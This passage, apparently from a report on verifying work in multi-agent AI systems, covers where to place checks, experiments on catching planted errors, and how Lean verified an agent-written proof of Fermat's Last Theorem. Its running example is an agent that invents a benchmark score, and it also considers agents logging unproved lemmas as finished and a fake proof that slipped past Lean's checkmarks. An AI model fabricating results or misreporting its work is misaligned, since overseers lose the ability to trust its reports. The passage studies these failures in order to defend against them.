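A warning may achieve little unless the system can also block the false claim or send it back. Xie and colleagues also tested their defence with one part removed at a time. Without any defence, 2.2% of runs ended free of the false claim. When the system still checked claims but could not block them or send them back, the figure was 3.1%, and these runs used more than four times as many tokens. When the system left messages whole instead of splitting them into claims, the figure was 40.0%, with large differences between runs.

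Agents left to themselves also seem to make poor use of records. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced, the agents rarely acted on recorded evidence that contradicted the error.

An ordinary program can recompute a hash at every hand-off and won't skip the step because a report sounds convincing. It can also detect when the runner's output file is missing, but the developer has to decide beforehand whether the analyst may continue without the file.

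## Where to check results and what the check must examine

A gate is a check that a result must pass before the next agent may use it. A developer who adds one has to decide where in the chain to put it and what it should examine. In the running example, the reviewer comes last, after the analyst and the writer have used the invented score, and checks only the subtraction.

### Reading, comparing and redoing

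A checker can read a report for plausibility, compare it with stored evidence, or redo the work. The table shows each kind of check applied to the runner's claim.

| Kind of check | What the checker does | What happens to the 84.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for plausibility | Asks whether the figure makes sense | It probably passes |
| Comparing with stored evidence | Opens the test output and counts the right answers | It fails, because there is no output |
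| Redoing the work | Runs the test on the 500 items | The real score replaces it |

Reading is the cheapest, and many of the superficial checks that Cemri and colleagues found were of this kind.

Comparing the runner's reported score with the output catches an invented score only if the team treats missing output as a failure. A runner that can write files could still pass by inventing the output too.

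Redoing the test would work even then, but it takes as much effort as an honest first run and can repeat an honest mistake, such as counting blank answers as correct. If the method's answers vary a little from run to run, a new score of 83.6% wouldn't prove that the runner invented the first one, though the team would have a real figure to use.

### The gate experiment

Singh and Pawar tested where a check should go by running their financial chain three ways: with no checks, with the number-matching program at every hand-off, and with the same program only on the final report. When the program ran at the hand-offs, the next agent received its corrections.

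| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered values still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 26 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 96 of 140 |
| Consistency score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check runs matters more than which tool it uses, and they say the two checked versions differed only in placement. But the end check could not change the report, because no agent came after it to correct any errors it detected. The 2.3-point difference between 60.7% and 58.4% must therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

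A fairer comparison would let the end check send the report back. In the earlier experiment without gates, a similar program found 67.1% of the planted errors in the reviewer's output, so an end check that could send reports back would probably have stopped many of them.

The number of checks also differed, three against one. This hardly affected detection, since the later gates caught almost nothing the first had missed, but it may have affected how many errors the agents removed. After the first gate, 70.2% of the altered values remained in the analyst's text, compared with 92.2% in the chain without checks. The drop was larger after the second gate, when 24.6% remained in the writer's text, compared with 65.9% without checks. Perhaps the agents needed a second correction, or the analyst mentioned the wrong value alongside the right one. Either way, one early gate might not have reduced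 the final figure to 16.2%.

The design also favoured the first gate because every planted error entered just before it. That gate can't catch mistakes made later, such as an error in the analyst's calculation.

Checking early is still worthwhile because the figure is in its original form, a later agent can act on the correction, and no other work depends on the figure yet. The results suggest that late checks are weaker, but not as weak as the third gate's detection rate of 10.7% implies. By the third gate, the writer's text contained only about 85 of the altered values, and the gate caught 37 errors, or 44% of that number. The first gate caught 261 when about 335 were present, or 78%.

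Singh and Pawar also recommend a check wherever the work of parallel agents is combined, and another before an agent saves anything to shared memory. They didn't test either check, but the one for memory makes sense because every later agent that searches the memory could find an error saved there.

### A small budget

To compare early and late checks, suppose a team of four agents produces 100 reports and the first agent puts a false figure in 10 of them. Each agent's work costs $1 per report and each check costs $0.50. A check at the first hand-off finds 92% of the false figures and a check at the end finds 67%, as Singh and Pawar's number matcher did without gates. After catching an error, the team reruns every agent that has already worked on that report.

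| Checks per report | Cost of checks | Cost of reruns | False figures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at the first hand-off | $50 | $9 | 0.8 |
| One at the end | $50 | $27 | 3.3 |
| One at each of three hand-offs | $150 | About $9 | About 0.8 |

With the same number of checks at the same price, the early check leaves fewer errors and costs less to act on. The last row assumes that the later checks add as little as they did in the experiment. If they do, the team would do better to spend the extra $100 on a more thorough check at the first hand-off.

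The answer changes if later agents make some of the errors, because only the end check can catch those. If the end check finds 67% of all errors, the early check catches more only when the first agent makes at least 73% of them (0.67 / 0.92). A team that doesn't know where its errors begin should probably find out before putting all its checks in one place.

### When a program can settle the matter

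In formal mathematics, a program can decide whether a proof is valid. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small program, accepts or rejects each step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state.

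The successful attempt used a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a graph linking each theorem to the smaller theorems it depends on. Agents use it to choose an open statement, prove it and submit the proof. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that studied debate, describe the rules for accepting a proof in *Prove2Me*:

1. The submission must prove exactly the statement on the platform, with nothing added or removed.
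2. It can't contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or any new axiom (a statement that Lean accepts without proof).
3. It must compile in the same version of Lean as the original statement.

A proof is both the result and the evidence for it, so an agent that only claimed to have one would have nothing to submit. The agent that runs the tests, by contrast, can send its score without the test output.

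Lean can't stop an agent from proposing a false theorem, so other agents usually reviewed each statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, describes some failures of this review. On the last day, an agent reported that a lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one) it had approved that morning was false. Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the first agent had only argued about. That evening, a different objection led a reviewer to recheck its reasoning and find that it had approved another false lemma. Lean would not have accepted a proof of either lemma, but agents could have wasted hours trying to write one.

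No agent in the published excerpts claims to have written a proof that it didn't write. But Claude chose most of the excerpts, so they can't establish that this never happened.

### What "Proved" meant

The platform marked the final theorem "Proved" on the evening of 17 August 2026. Several agents queried it again to make sure, but they were all reading the same status, so their queries did not independently confirm that the proof was complete. One agent was more careful and told the team that the theorem was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

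The caution was justified because Prove2Me compiled each proof separately and took the theorems that proof relied on as given. As part of the recheck, the agent planned to search for loops, a formal version of circular reporting in which a theorem would depend on itself through other theorems.

The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. A day later, it built them as a single project that would fail if the final theorem relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Two outside tools then accepted the proof. One replayed it through Lean's kernel and confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and the other was a separate version of the kernel written in another programming language.

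Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, also compiled the code and looked for signs of cheating. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about 100 lines, which turned out to define a harmless shortcut.

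Someone who looks only at Lean's checkmarks can still be misled. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug that made Lean give two different results for the same operation on a piece of text. The company used the contradiction to write a tiny fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean displayed as checked. The bug was outside Lean's kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. The fake proof depended on an extra axiom that was visible in Lean's list of the proof's axioms, so Anthropic's final build would have rejected it.

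### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

In November 2026, Martin and colleagues described a repeat of the work without Prove2Me or a researcher directing it. One lead agent assigned tasks to 999 helpers, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. Finished proofs went to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them.

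The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first project, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. It had a considerable head start because it received 60 statements to prove, the definitions they used, and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

The database and the repository carried different risks. If a helper logged a lemma in the database as finished without proving it, other agents might lose time planning around the entry, but the grader would have no valid proof to accept. The false entry could therefore delay the team without making its final theorem false. In the running example, the team has only the equivalent of the database entry.

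### Whether the statement says what was meant

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't confirm that the statement means what its author intended. This was easy to check for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement is one line long and the team could compare it with the version in Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

Other statements are harder to translate. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 formal statements with proofs. An automated check classified 73.6% as true and non-trivial, but only about 43% expressed the original problem. Some of the others expressed a true side fact, and many only equated something with itself. The 43% is a rough estimate from one person's audit of 45 examples.

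The same problem arises when developers prove that a program meets its specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026) audited about 2,000 formal specifications for fixing real software issues. In 28.0% of them, the only fault was that the specification misdescribed the issue. A program could satisfy such a specification and still not fix the issue.

AI judges that only read a Lean statement can miss that it mistranslates the original problem. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), two models judged 225 statements that automated tests had flagged, and both approved the same 17. When the researchers told them that Lean had accepted two different answers to a problem that has only one, both models reversed all 17 verdicts. The message was leading, so the models may have partly deferred to it, but two accepted answers are concrete evidence of a mistranslation,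 which neither model had found by reading.

Prove2Me requires a person to approve only the main theorem, its definitions and the most important intermediate results, while agents can add other lemmas freely. To help people who don't read Lean, an agent that hasn't seen the original translates the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the result with the original. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for formalising mathematical texts, also relies on human audits for this step, partly because model reviewers may share blind spots.

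### When another agent has the final say

Most work has no checker like Lean's kernel. In Anthropic's 45-agent search for security flaws, another agent, the arbiter, made the final decision on each finding. The team using Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, and the team using the weaker Opus 4.8 found 41.

The arbiter had to decide whether each flaw was new and whether it was valid. It can check that a flaw is new by comparing it with a list of earlier findings, but to check that it is valid, it may need to run the program and trigger the fault, because a convincing description could be wrong. Anthropic doesn't say whether the arbiter did this or how often its decisions were mistaken. The figure of 266 is therefore harder to interpret than the figure of 29,511 theorems, which anyone with a large enough computer can recheck.

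Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview agents separately, each assigned to a particular part of the code. They found 21 flaws, 12 of which were among the 266. This overlap gives some support to those 12. The separate agents' failure to find the others is only weak evidence against them, because these agents used about a quarter as many tokens and were not told to search the parts of the code where the team made roughly half of its findings.

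A separate arbiter is still useful because it isn't judging its own findings. But if it runs on the same model as the other agents, it may share their mistakes. Reproducing a reported flaw gives it much better grounds for a decision than several agents agreeing that the description sounds right.

### False alarms, cost and delay

A stricter check usually catches more errors but also rejects more good work. *Fyan* (2026) compared two ways of judging whether a formal statement matched its source. The simpler judge missed 27 bad statements and wrongly rejected 8 good ones. The stricter one missed 19 and rejected 39. Some of those 39 rejections may have been correct, since the original labels had accepted at least one statement that was false because it left out a condition. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), people reviewed 74 statements that an automated judge had rejected and found 16 of them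 faithful.

False alarms matter more when fabrications are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports contain a fabricated result, and a check catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the sound reports. It raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. When most alarms are false, a team may start to ignore them, and agents may redo correct work.

Singh and Pawar report one false alarm in 266 interventions by their gates. However, 266 is also the number of planted errors that the gates caught, so the count probably leaves out any other true figures that the gates flagged. The program also had reference values to compare the numbers with. In the earlier experiment, these included the researcher's text from before the errors were planted, and a real team wouldn't have that text.

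Corrections can cause problems too. In 87 of the 266 cases, the wrong value disappeared but the right one never replaced it, which left a gap in the report. This may help explain the lower consistency score. But part of the 0.51-point difference between the two checked versions is probably chance, because reports in the end-check version scored 0.28 points higher than those with no check, even though the end check changed nothing. The score also measured only internal consistency, so a consistent report based on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

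The three gates together added about 0.9 seconds, while each agent took three to five seconds. Checking the Fermat proof also took much less time than writing it. A full build takes almost six hours on a 96-core machine, while the agents needed 11 days to write the proof. The Next Web estimates that the proof's output tokens would have cost about $300,000 at list prices, although Anthropic used an internal model and presumably paid less.

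An empirical result like the runner's score has no such shortcut, because repeating the test takes about as much work as running it the first time. The team could compare every score with its output file, which takes seconds, and repeat only the tests that an important decision depends on.

Human review can take much longer than either. Mathlib has about 3,000 open submissions, with more than 600 active in its review queue, and Buzzard says Mathlib doesn't currently accept reviews by AI. If a team of agents has to wait for a person at every hand-off, it loses most of the speed that made it attractive. Prove2Me avoids this by having people approve the main statements before the agents start, so only Lean has to check the thousands of proofs that follow.
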